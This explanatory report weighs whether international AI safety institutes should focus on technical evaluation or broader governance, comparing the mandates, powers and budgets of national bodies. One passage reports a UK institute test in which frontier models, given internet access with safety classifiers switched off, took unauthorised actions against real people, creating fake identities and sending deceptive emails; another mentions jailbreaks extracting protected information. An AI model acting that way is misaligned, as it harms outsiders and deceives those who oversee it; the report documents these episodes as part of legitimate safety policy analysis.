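# What International AI Safety Bodies Should Prioritise: Technical Evaluation or Broader Governance

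## The bodies and the choice they face

An AI safety institute is a government body with technical staff that studies and tests advanced AI systems. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. About a dozen governments now have such a body, though several use "security", "standards" or another word in its name instead of "safety". Nine countries and the European Union work together in an international network.

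People in and around these bodies disagree about what the bodies should do first. Some want them to concentrate on testing and the methods behind it, where they have skills that few other parts of government can match. Others think tests capture too little of what AI does to people, and want them to take up social effects, regulation, accountability when things go wrong, and how much say poorer countries get. Staff and money are short, so the order matters. If a small team spends a month studying how teenagers use chatbots, it has a month less to test whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen.

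### Evaluations, standards and rules

The institutes' basic product is the evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise patients' notes. A tester collects 500 sets of notes, has the model summarise each one, and counts the summaries that mention a drug or diagnosis that isn't in the notes. If 15 do, the error rate is 3%. Another tester using different notes and differently worded instructions might get 1% or 6%, and someone still has to decide whether 3% is good enough for a hospital.

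A standard, which is an agreed written specification for how to do or measure something, deals with the first gap. Here it would specify how many sets of notes to use, how to word the instructions, and how to count a summary that is half wrong. Following it is voluntary unless a law adopts it. The second gap needs a rule, such as one forbidding hospitals to use any model with an error rate above 1%, and an authority with the power to enforce it.

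US car safety regulation combines testing with legally binding standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs cars with dummies inside into walls, publishes the data and prescribes national standards, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. In *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, focused instead on the same agency's five-star crash ratings. Most carmakers join the ratings programme voluntarily because safety helps sell cars, and CSIS suggested that AI safety institutes could grow into similar arbiters. An institute modelled on the ratings would need different powers from one modelled on the legal standards, because ratings work by influencing buyers while legal standards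 depend on the state.

The British institute was set up to inform decisions by ministers and companies, not to make those decisions for them. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government defined evaluations as systematic assessments of a system's safety-relevant properties and said they were not a pass/fail test. The institute would not declare any system "safe" or be responsible for release decisions, and it was "not a regulator".

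Evaluations come in several forms. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. Pre-deployment testing happens before a model's public release, so the developer must grant access. Automated evaluations score individual answers without a person marking them. The scorer is often a large language model, the kind of text-trained AI behind ChatGPT, as the Australian government explains in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

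### From a British taskforce to a network of ten

The first institute grew out of a taskforce that the UK government announced in April 2023 with £100 million. Its original purpose was wider than testing. Ministers told Parliament that September that the money was to help the country adopt safe AI, and that they had changed the name from Foundation Model Taskforce to Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its role in evaluating risk. ("Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time.) When the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, he found one frontier AI researcher in the whole department. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, since otherwise companies would be "marking their own homework". The report also announced secondments from the Collective Intelligence Project,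 a non-profit, to develop "social evaluations", so even this early, very technical team had some interest in effects on society.

The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Representatives of the European Union and 28 countries, including China, agreed a declaration resolving to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety. The British taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (since February 2025 the AI Security Institute), while the taskforce's work on finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI capabilities remained with the parent ministry. The United States announced its own institute at the summit, and TIME described both institutes as a way to give governments the technical capacity to evaluate cutting-edge systems. The American body has since changed its name twice and is now the Center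 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which declared a "shared ambition" to build a network that would speed up the science of AI safety. Germany and Italy were among the signatories, and CSIS counted both as potential members of the network. But the list of members that the US government confirmed that September included Kenya, which had not signed, and left out Germany and Italy.

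The network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members were, and still are:

- **Europe:** the United Kingdom, France and, as a member in its own right, the European Union
- **North America:** the United States and Canada
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia
- **Africa:** Kenya

Some of them had no institute to send. Kenya and Australia had not yet said whether they would create one, according to CSIS, and France was represented by a research programme that was still being developed. Australia and France have since set up national bodies.

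While the institutes were organising, the summits that had produced them turned to other subjects. Seoul added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, and safety was to be one of five topics at the Paris summit of February 2025. In response, the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, published *A Recommendation for the First Meeting of AI Safety Institutes*, which urged the new network to "reclaim safety as the focus of international conversations on AI".

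The network has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, below "the Network") since December 2025. The UK institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports on a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, by which time the members had finished their first joint guidance. They chose to cover automated evaluations because, according to the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), new outside testers will probably run those first.

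### A mission statement open to two readings

At San Francisco the ten members issued a short mission statement. In it the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) named four areas of joint work:

- **Research:** advancing research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI together with outside scientists, and sharing the most relevant results.
- **Testing:** building common best practices, perhaps through joint testing exercises, in which several institutes run agreed tests on the same models and compare notes.
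- **Guidance:** finding shared approaches, for example to interpreting test results.
- **Inclusion:** engaging countries and partners in all regions and at all levels of development by sharing information and technical tools.

Each of the four carries an "as appropriate" or a "where appropriate", so no member took on a firm duty.

The wording supports a narrow reading. The members called their institutes "technical organisations" and wrote that the heads of the institutes had come together to drive "technical alignment on AI safety research, testing, and guidance", which covers three of the four areas but not inclusion. Inclusion meant helping more people take part in the science and practice of AI safety, and the text doesn't offer outsiders a vote on what to test.

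But the members also wrote that their institutes play "a crucial role in guiding the responsible development and deployment of AI systems", and that they wanted countries "at all stages of development" to share in the benefits. A body that took those aims literally would soon be working on much more than test methods.

Much depends on how "safety" is defined, and the mission statement does not define it. The UK government's founding paper for its institute covered many types of harm, including "physical, psychological, social, or economic harms", and set out plans to evaluate bias, privacy, manipulation and effects on democracy. CSIS followed the US institute in using the term only for problems with the most advanced systems, and noted that people disagree on whether it includes ethics and bias. An old hiring program that marks down older applicants would be a safety problem under the British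 definition, though the institute would take it on only if the potential for harm were high. CSIS's usage would exclude it because the program is far from the most advanced.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) had left the same ambiguity. It called human rights, fairness, bias and privacy "critically important" and welcomed work on them in existing international forums, but devoted its own agenda for cooperation to frontier risk. Readers can take this as leaving the wider subjects to other forums or as treating them and frontier risk as belonging together.

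The programme in San Francisco does not settle the matter either. The organisers billed it as a technical working meeting on testing models, assessing the risks of advanced systems, and managing synthetic content, meaning AI-generated images, audio and text. The last topic concerns fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse imagery, which are social harms as much as engineering problems. According to the launch fact sheet from the US standards agency, NIST (2024), governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, under an agenda that invited social scientists and humanists as well as engineers.

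Together, the founding texts commit the members to using technical methods to pursue fairly broad goals, so advocates of either agenda can quote them honestly. The wording alone does not settle who is right.

### Two agendas and the tasks between them

The technical agenda consists of work on evaluation methods, testing, safety research and technical guidance. In practice this means:

- designing evaluations and checking that they measure what the tester intends
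- testing models before and after release, by red-teaming among other methods
- researching safeguards and the ways in which attackers get round them
- writing guidance on how to run a test and report the result

The broader governance agenda includes all of that and adds:

- studying what AI does to jobs, mental health, elections or discrimination
- helping to write rules, such as the test result at which a developer must delay a release
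- working out who is liable when a system causes harm
- collecting reports of incidents and seeing that someone acts on them
- deciding how countries share the benefits of AI, and which of them take part in the decisions

Some tasks involve both technical evaluation and governance, and incident reporting is the clearest case. When an AI agent wipes a company's records, finding out why is technical work, and testers could learn what to look for from a collection of such cases. Deciding who must report, whether the public may read the reports and whether the developer pays is governance. The governments in Seoul listed "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" as a possible joint step, but six months later the Network did not mention it in any of its four areas.

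Multilingual testing involves both technical measurement and choices that better measurement cannot settle. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but comply with it in Swahili, and a tester can measure the difference. For this reason, the members had agreed by February 2026 that evaluations should consider languages and cultures, as the UK institute reported in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. But someone still has to choose which languages come first and decide what counts as a harmful answer in Kenya or Korea.

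The members also agreed that evaluators should test both the bare model and the whole AI system, meaning the product with its instructions, filters and tools, but they have not settled how. A realistic test of a product has to imitate the people who use it. To imitate them well, testers must first study them, which is close to research on social effects.

Even a test with no social content needs a purpose set from outside the test. In advice that the UK institute summarised in July 2026, France's institute told evaluators with limited resources to start by asking what decision a test will inform and for whom. The two agendas are therefore distinct but overlap, and the dispute is mostly about which one an institute's next hire should work on.

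### Where the positions part

Four positions recur in the debate:

- **Narrow technical focus:** institutes should put evaluation methods and testing first, because few others can do this work and because governments that disagree on policy can still do it together.
- **Social effects and use in context:** institutes should also study what AI does to people in the places where they use it, because tests of a model on its own miss much of the harm.
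- **Standards and rules:** institutes should tie their tests to agreed standards and to legal consequences, because a bad result that obliges nobody to act protects nobody.
- **Other forums:** the wider questions deserve international work, but bodies such as the United Nations and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, should lead it and call on the institutes for technical advice.

Some people hold more than one of these views. In *AI safety concerns transcend borders* (2024), Will LaRivee of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, called for a mandate "clear of contentious policy debates" and a community of "technical experts rather than regulators". LaRivee also looked ahead to a Network that advises standards bodies, talks to the UN and includes more countries. New America, also a think tank, wanted a wider conversation from the start. Its *To Ensure a Responsible AI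 Future, We Need Global Cooperation* (2024) proposed separate dialogues among civil society, academics, policymakers and business leaders, to run alongside the Network, without asking the institutes to host them.

The positions differ on three questions of fact. One is whether shared tests give results that governments can rely on. After the Network's first joint exercise, NIST reported that small differences in method can affect the results. If that problem is serious, there is a strong case for putting work on methods first, and anyone who wants to write tests into law has to wait for that work or accept the errors.

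Another question is whether a technical mandate keeps a body out of politics. LaRivee's case relies heavily on the idea that it does. If governments redirect or silence technical bodies anyway, an institute that gave up the wider agenda to stay independent gained too little in return.

The last is how much a wider agenda would take away from testing. CSIS found in 2024 that the more established institutes had about 20 to 30 staff each, and advised the Network to carry out a few projects well. It was also open to adding members, but warned that the group could become less nimble. How much this matters depends on where the extra staff come from. Testing loses capacity if an engineer is moved over to read incident reports, but not if a sociologist is hired with new money.

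## How the national institutes' mandates differ

Of the Network's ten members, only the European Union is represented by a body that can compel AI companies to act. Its AI Office can demand documents and access to a model, and the European Commission, which the office is part of, can fine a company that refuses. The other members' institutes test models that anyone can use or that developers agree to share.

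The members also differ greatly in size. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the US centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The table compares all ten members. Its figures for 2022 and 2024 come mostly from a policy brief, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* by Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024). These older figures do not show current budgets, since some were one-off setup money and others cover several years.

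| Member and body | Host | Stated remit | Legal powers over developers | Money and staff | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Test advanced AI and research its risks | None | About $80 million a year (2026); dozens of researchers (2024) | Yes |
| US: CAISSI | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Evaluate capabilities, find vulnerabilities, develop voluntary standards | None | $10 million a year (2026); about a dozen staff (2024) | Stopped in 2026 |
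| EU: AI Office | European Commission | Enforce the rules for general-purpose models and evaluate them | Can demand information and access, order changes, and seek fines | €46.5 million for setup (2024); over 125 staff (2025) | Limited by confidentiality rules |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Evaluation methods and standards | None | No clear figure (2024) | Testing guides, joint tests |
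| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | ETRI, a state research institute | Evaluation and safety research | None; the science ministry enforces the AI law | About 30 staff planned (2024) | Joint tests |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | Nanyang Technological University | Research on testing and safeguards | None | $37 million for setup (2022) | Joint tests |
| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation ministry | Research on risks of advanced AI | None | C$50 million over five years (2024) | Joint tests |
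| France: INESIA | Prime minister's security secretariat and economy ministry | Coordinate evaluation across existing state bodies | None | No clear figure (2024) | Joint tests |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Test AI and advise ministries and regulators | None | A$29.9 million (announced 2025) | Guidance, joint tests |
| Kenya: joined without an institute | Information and communications ministry | National AI strategy | None | No separate body to fund | Joint tests |

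### The first wave and who still belongs to it

By October 2024 seven jurisdictions had an institute or something like one. Araujo and colleagues called the British, American and Japanese bodies a "first wave" because their governments set them up within a few months of each other, under the strong influence of the British taskforce and the Bletchley summit. All three were technical bodies whose staff ran experiments and tests. They were also governmental, and state backing helped them bring other governments together, but they had no regulatory powers. They focused on safety, meaning serious risks from the most advanced systems, and left AI in areas such as health to the agencies already responsible for them.

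The brief sorted the institutes' work into research, standards and cooperation, and placed evaluations at the centre of all three. For example, developing a test of whether a model helps people make a biological weapon is research, and comparing the results with another country's institute is cooperation. Standards work ranged from drafting common test procedures, as in Japan and the United States, to setting standards that feed directly into regulation, as in the EU.

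Some analysts were already warning in 2024 that bodies built on this model could neglect fairness and bias, or innovation and national competitiveness, duplicate the work of standards organisations, and become less impartial through closeness to industry. Araujo and colleagues called their account of the model a simplified snapshot. It still fits the British and Japanese institutes. The American centre remains a technical government body without regulatory powers, but security agencies have taken over the most important decisions about testing, and the centre no longer publishes its results. The account never fitted the EU's AI Office, which is a regulator.

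### Britain: deep access without legal powers

The UK institute shows how much testing a body can do by consent. In July 2026 it tested the hacking abilities of two leading models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off key safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests, which ordinary customers can't do. The models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails.

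The institute made the episode public although its own test setup had contributed to it, and said it was building new network controls and real-time monitoring. Evidently, a body that depends on developers' goodwill can publish findings that embarrass both the developers and itself. Access is still voluntary, however, and if a developer declined next time, the institute could complain to ministers but couldn't compel the developer to provide it.

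Its funding has grown a lot. The 2024 brief put it at £100 million until 2030, but the ratio that ABC News reported implies about $80 million a year, which would use up the £100 million in less than two years. The American allocation was $10 million in 2024 and is the same now.

### The United States: a centre beside the main process

When the Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, it presented the centre as a "primary point of contact" for testing and research, according to CIO Dive, a technology news site. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the department would evaluate what AI systems can do and look for vulnerabilities and threats in both American and foreign systems. The centre could not require companies to hand over their models and relied on voluntary cooperation, as it had under President Biden.

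A year later, on 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave much of the testing of the most capable models to other agencies. Most of the order concerns cyber defence. Agencies got 30 days to start strengthening federal computer systems, to form a clearinghouse that works with industry to find and fix software flaws, and to help organisations such as rural hospitals and local utilities obtain security tools. The attorney general must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

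Section 3 of the order covers testing. The Treasury, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, got 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and to design a voluntary framework for giving the government access to such models. They had to consult several White House officials and the director of NIST, the parent agency of the US centre, but the order doesn't mention the centre itself. The NSA's director decides which models pass the threshold, and the order doesn't list NIST's director among the people to consult on that decision.

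For a company with a new model, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. The company asks the government whether the model is covered, and the NSA's director decides, using the classified benchmarks.
2. If it is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
3. The company and the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.
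4. The company releases the model more widely when it chooses.

The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, so officials may see it well over a month before the public does. Every step is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new models.

As worded, the order's threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually helpful to someone making a pathogen wouldn't reach it. The finished framework may be broader, but outsiders know its contents only from press reports. The White House said it had met its deadline in early August and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios's *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A day later, sources told Axios that the administration had no plans to publish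 the document and that only the companies taking part would see the details, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

Nolan's sources gave more details about the framework. It reportedly applies to closed-source models that are state of the art and present national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said that neither condition was clearly defined. Officials want companies to submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and a group from across the administration runs the review. During the review, the model sits in a high-security environment where even the developer's staff have limited access. Limiting staff access could matter quite a lot, because a company can cause harm by using an unreleased model internally.

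The framework doesn't appear to cover open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. That would leave out the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. Some developers of open-weight models don't welcome the exemption because they fear customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved.

Critics also doubt that the arrangement is as voluntary in practice as it is in the order's text. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime". That description goes beyond the legal text, since the order has no penalty for companies that stay out. But the framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check how much informal pressure comes with it. The Federation of American Scientists objected in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside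 expert in a position to catch errors. The federation proposed that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go further and put oversight in a civilian-led framework.

A second executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), changed agencies' vocabulary more than their powers. Signed on 29 September, it requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, and the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress. The US centre's current name uses the new term.

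The same day, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as voluntary. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, listed the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. By November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, so the accord gave the centre no clear new role. The October announcement of a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI, covered in *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (ABC News, 2026), did not give it one either.

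The centre has meanwhile lost capacity and visibility. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*), and Congress began asking why in August. Its director resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Two White House officials have been invited to co-manage the centre (Reuters, 2026, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). So the US representative in the Network may know little about its own government's most important tests, and may not be free to share what it does know.

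### The European Union: an evaluator that can enforce

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, national authorities enforce most of the rules for AI products such as hiring software. The Commission has exclusive powers over the providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and relies on the AI Office to exercise those powers. The office's remit is therefore narrower than Araujo and colleagues described when they wrote that it regulates the whole European AI market.

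Since 2 August 2025, the Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to document how they built the model and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. If a model has "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, test it adversarially, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a level that leading models passed some time ago.

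The Commission couldn't enforce these duties for the first year. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the date set in the Act. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office can start by requesting documents and information. If those don't settle whether the company is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can require access to the model through its API or by further technical means, including the source code. It can then require the company to comply with its duties or reduce a risk, and in serious cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines, including those for refusing access to a model, can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

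An evaluation by the AI Office has a different legal weight from one by the British institute, even if both run the same test on the same model. A bad result from the British institute is only advice, but one from the AI Office can become evidence in a case against the company, which may want to challenge the method, see the data and appeal. The AI Office therefore needs tests that can withstand such a challenge, while an advisory body can report a preliminary finding and say how unsure it is.

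### The other seven members

Japan's institute, founded in February 2024, has changed the least of the first-wave bodies. It works on evaluations and voluntary standards for companies. A 2025 Japanese AI law lets the government investigate problems and advise companies, but it sets no penalties and doesn't give the institute enforcement powers.

South Korea's government separates testing from enforcement. Its institute opened in November 2024 inside ETRI, a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications, and has a legal basis in the AI framework law that took effect in January 2026. The science ministry can investigate companies and order corrections. Fines under the law go up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. Korean tests could therefore inform enforcement, but the maximum fine is trivial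 for a large developer.

Singapore's government gave the role of national institute to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University. Because its researchers work at a university, it fits only loosely into the "governmental" part of the typology. Canada's institute, launched in November 2024, is part of the innovation ministry and relies on national research organisations for much of its science. It shares the abbreviation CAISI with the US centre, which used it until this autumn, so "CAISI" in documents from 2025 could refer to either.

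Araujo and colleagues thought France would probably start a second wave of institutes that prioritised innovation alongside safety. In January 2025 the government created INESIA, a national institute for evaluating and securing AI, but did not make it a separate legal entity. It brings together four existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory, and a government team that analyses digital platforms. This avoids building a new organisation, but the staff have other duties and managers.

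In November 2025, Australia announced an institute to test AI systems and advise ministries and regulators, which keep their existing powers. Kenya published a national AI strategy in March 2025. It can take part in joint work through its ministry and local researchers, but would need money and new staff before it could run a testing programme like Britain's.

### India and China outside the Network

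India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025. Its coordinating office is in the government's IndiaAI programme, and universities and other partner organisations around the country do the research. The institute has no regulatory powers. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues noted that Indian discussions of AI paid particular attention to health, education and agriculture. They suggested that institutes combining safety with the benefits of AI might appeal to developing countries.

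The Chinese case is harder to classify. The brief described a Chinese AI Safety Network that seemed to have little government involvement, and questioned whether its listed projects were joint work. In February 2025 a group of leading Chinese universities, laboratories and state-linked research organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes. It can speak for much of China's expert community, but as an association of existing organisations it doesn't have a single testing staff or budget comparable with Britain's. A foreign institute that agrees a test method with the association can't assume the Chinese state has also agreed to it.

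### What all members can share, and what the law reserves to some

Every member can take part in work that needs no legal power, such as designing evaluations together, comparing scores, researching safeguards and writing guidance. Models that anyone can download are the easiest to test, because no developer has to grant access and all the institutes can be sure they are testing the same model. The US framework also appears not to cover these models.

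Cooperation on closed, unreleased models is harder. The British institute may hold a model under conditions that forbid sharing it. The AI Act requires EU officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. American benchmarks for hacking are classified, and Axios found it unclear whether any foreign government could count as a trusted partner. Even if the members agreed on a method and ran it separately, some might be unable to share their results with the others.

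The AI Office's role as an enforcer also complicates information sharing within the group. A developer that voluntarily shares a model with the UK institute may worry that the findings will reach the AI Office and lead to a formal request for documents. The institutes can reduce this worry by agreeing in advance what they will pass on, but this makes their discussions somewhat less candid.

Only part of the broader governance agenda requires legal powers. An institute without regulatory powers can study how chatbots affect teenagers or whether hiring systems discriminate, provided it has staff, data and government funding. It can also invite researchers from more countries into joint tests without a new statute. Any institute can advise lawmakers on binding limits and liability, but among the Network's members only the EU's AI Office, together with the Commission, can impose a limit.

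Any institute could open an incident database now and ask companies to contribute voluntarily, but a company might not report an embarrassing failure. The AI Act, however, requires providers of the largest models on the European market to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

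## The case for a narrow technical agenda

Supporters of a narrow technical agenda see most institutes' lack of legal powers as a strength. They want the institutes to improve tests, run them and explain the results, and others to decide how to respond.

### What LaRivee and CSIS proposed

Writing in the week before the Network's first meeting, LaRivee started from past failures. A New York City chatbot had given small business owners unlawful advice, and new "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) had led several large language models to reveal protected information. Codes of conduct already called for independent evaluation, but companies followed them inconsistently.

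LaRivee proposed keeping the Network out of policy disputes and focusing it on evaluation methods, red-teaming and other safety mechanisms. Its technical experts would send reports to policymaking institutions. LaRivee expected this to spare the Network political trouble and attract more contributors, who would share more information. The Network would also contact researchers in Latin America and Africa, where most countries had no institute, and ask companies to report on the safety commitments they had made in Seoul.

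Later, the Network would advise international standards bodies, as NIST had done on cybersecurity. It would also establish contact with policy organisations such as the UN's AI advisory body, so that their recommendations rested on sound technical knowledge. It would admit more countries and hear from more academics and civil society groups. The proposal therefore keeps the Network's work narrow while letting it consult fairly widely. Courtney Lang, also of the Atlantic Council, likewise wanted concrete progress on safety metrics and early contact with standards bodies.

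CSIS proposed a work plan based on a similar view. Cooperation takes staff time and perhaps money, so CSIS wanted the ten members to pick the projects that would achieve the most for the resources spent. They would start with a shared research agenda and then develop a common approach to testing. At the least, they should all mean the same thing by "red-teaming". They could then develop joint evaluation tools.

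Under the plan, the members would also publish a statement of their goals, research agenda and working methods, and might add a list of the specific risks they would test for. The San Francisco meeting and the Paris summit in February 2025 would serve as deadlines, with meetings perhaps every six months after that. Institutes with more staff and experience would do more of the work and get more say in return.

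The members issued their mission statement on time, but without a list of risks. Their first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, took until July 2026. It omits red-teaming, the interpretation of results, and most of the special problems of testing AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. If ten members need 20 months to agree on how to run the simplest kind of test, adding liability and labour markets to their agenda looks unwise. The delay may also have come from assigning too few people to the work.

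The position rests on five claims, some of which could be false while others are true, though neither LaRivee nor CSIS sets out the reasoning as a formal argument.

### Governments that disagree on policy can agree on measurement

CSIS compared shared definitions to a measuring stick. Suppose a test scores how much a model helps with hacking, from 0 to 100, and a new model gets 40. Two governments could both use that score even if one forbade anything above 30 and the other allowed anything up to 60. Developers would also benefit, since they would not have to prove a product safe by ten different measures in ten countries.

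There is some evidence that experts can agree on technical evaluation even when their countries govern AI differently. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that the EU, China and the United States take different approaches to governance, while experts in many jurisdictions agree that current evaluations fall short. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that by February 2026 the Network's members had agreed on eight points, including that evaluators should state their purpose in advance, estimate how uncertain a result is, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. American, Chinese and other specialists have even held unofficial talks on how to test military AI. Nearly two years of these talks led to *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), published by CNAS,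 a Washington think tank.

The claim holds if governments disagree mainly about what to do with a result rather than how to get it. The agreement so far doesn't establish that, because hardly anyone would oppose clear objectives or repeatable tests. Agreement would be harder to reach on a method that makes one country's models look better than another's. NIST (2026) wrote that its centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, as well as for rigorous measurement, and the US government has not promised to set those interests aside in such a case.

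### Governments lack the expertise, and institutes can supply it

In the founding paper for its institute, the UK government argued that it could not make effective policy until it understood the technology better. It added that only governments could run tests related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. CSIS saw a similar gap in technical understanding in international forums. The G7's code of conduct tells AI developers to identify, evaluate and reduce risks but says little about how, and the diplomats who often staff such initiatives lack deep technical knowledge.

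This supports a narrow agenda only if the institutes can hire the experts and few others can do the same work. The UK institute has hired them, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with drawing top technical people into government for less than companies pay. Several other national institutes use its evaluation software, Inspect.

But Cavanaugh and Camilleri also point to growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. The institutes will probably keep their advantage longest in tests that need secret knowledge, such as those on weapons. The Network wrote its July guidance for outside evaluators, so its members evidently expect others to do much of the routine testing.

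### Companies share more with a body that cannot punish them

In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, consulted people from industry, academia and civil society about a planned UK AI law. Its paper *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) recommended giving the UK's AI Safety Institute a legal basis and more independence from ministers, but not making it a regulator, because that would undermine its trusted position. The law could still make companies' safety commitments binding if another body enforced them.

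The UK institute has kept to the advisory role. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it said it wanted to contribute expertise to an industry-wide effort and was not seeking to mandate requirements. By April 2026 it had tested over 30 models, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament.

Those tests show that companies will share models with a body that can't punish them, but not that they share because it can't. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggests that companies probably cooperated with the British and American governments because they were located in those countries and so were more exposed to government pressure.

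Events in September 2026 favour that explanation. The White House reportedly asked leading developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The institute was no more able to punish companies during those 17 days than before, but the companies' home government wanted something different.

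An earlier sign of trouble came in 2024, when Computer Weekly covered MPs' concern that some developers had reportedly not given the institute the pre-release access they had promised.

Companies that have granted access may still be franker with a safety institute that can't penalise them, for instance about a safeguard that doesn't work. But that depends on what the institute does with the information. The Tony Blair Institute's plan would let the safety institute pass relevant findings to regulators, who could use them against developers that broke their commitments. A company that expects this has some of the same reasons to be cautious as it would if the safety institute could fine it.

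### A small body does one thing well

CSIS's advice to take on only a few projects doesn't specify which ones. Adan and colleagues offered three criteria: a topic should be urgent and important, suit the institutes' particular skills, and benefit from several institutes working on it together. They thought that evaluations, agreement on safety practices, and information sharing met all three. A study of chatbots and teenage loneliness might be just as urgent, but a university psychology department could do it at least as well.

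A wider remit can also bring conflicting aims. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* notes that the EU AI Office and Singapore's centre have to balance safety against innovation and AI adoption. An institute that only tests AI systems has less reason to want favourable results.

Specialising makes sense if extra tasks would fall on the same people, and if somebody else does the work that the institute declines. Adan and colleagues did not dismiss the topics they left out, and argued only that another forum might suit those topics better. If no other body has the money or the will to take them on, a narrow institute is still efficient, but the public gets no protection from the harms outside its remit.

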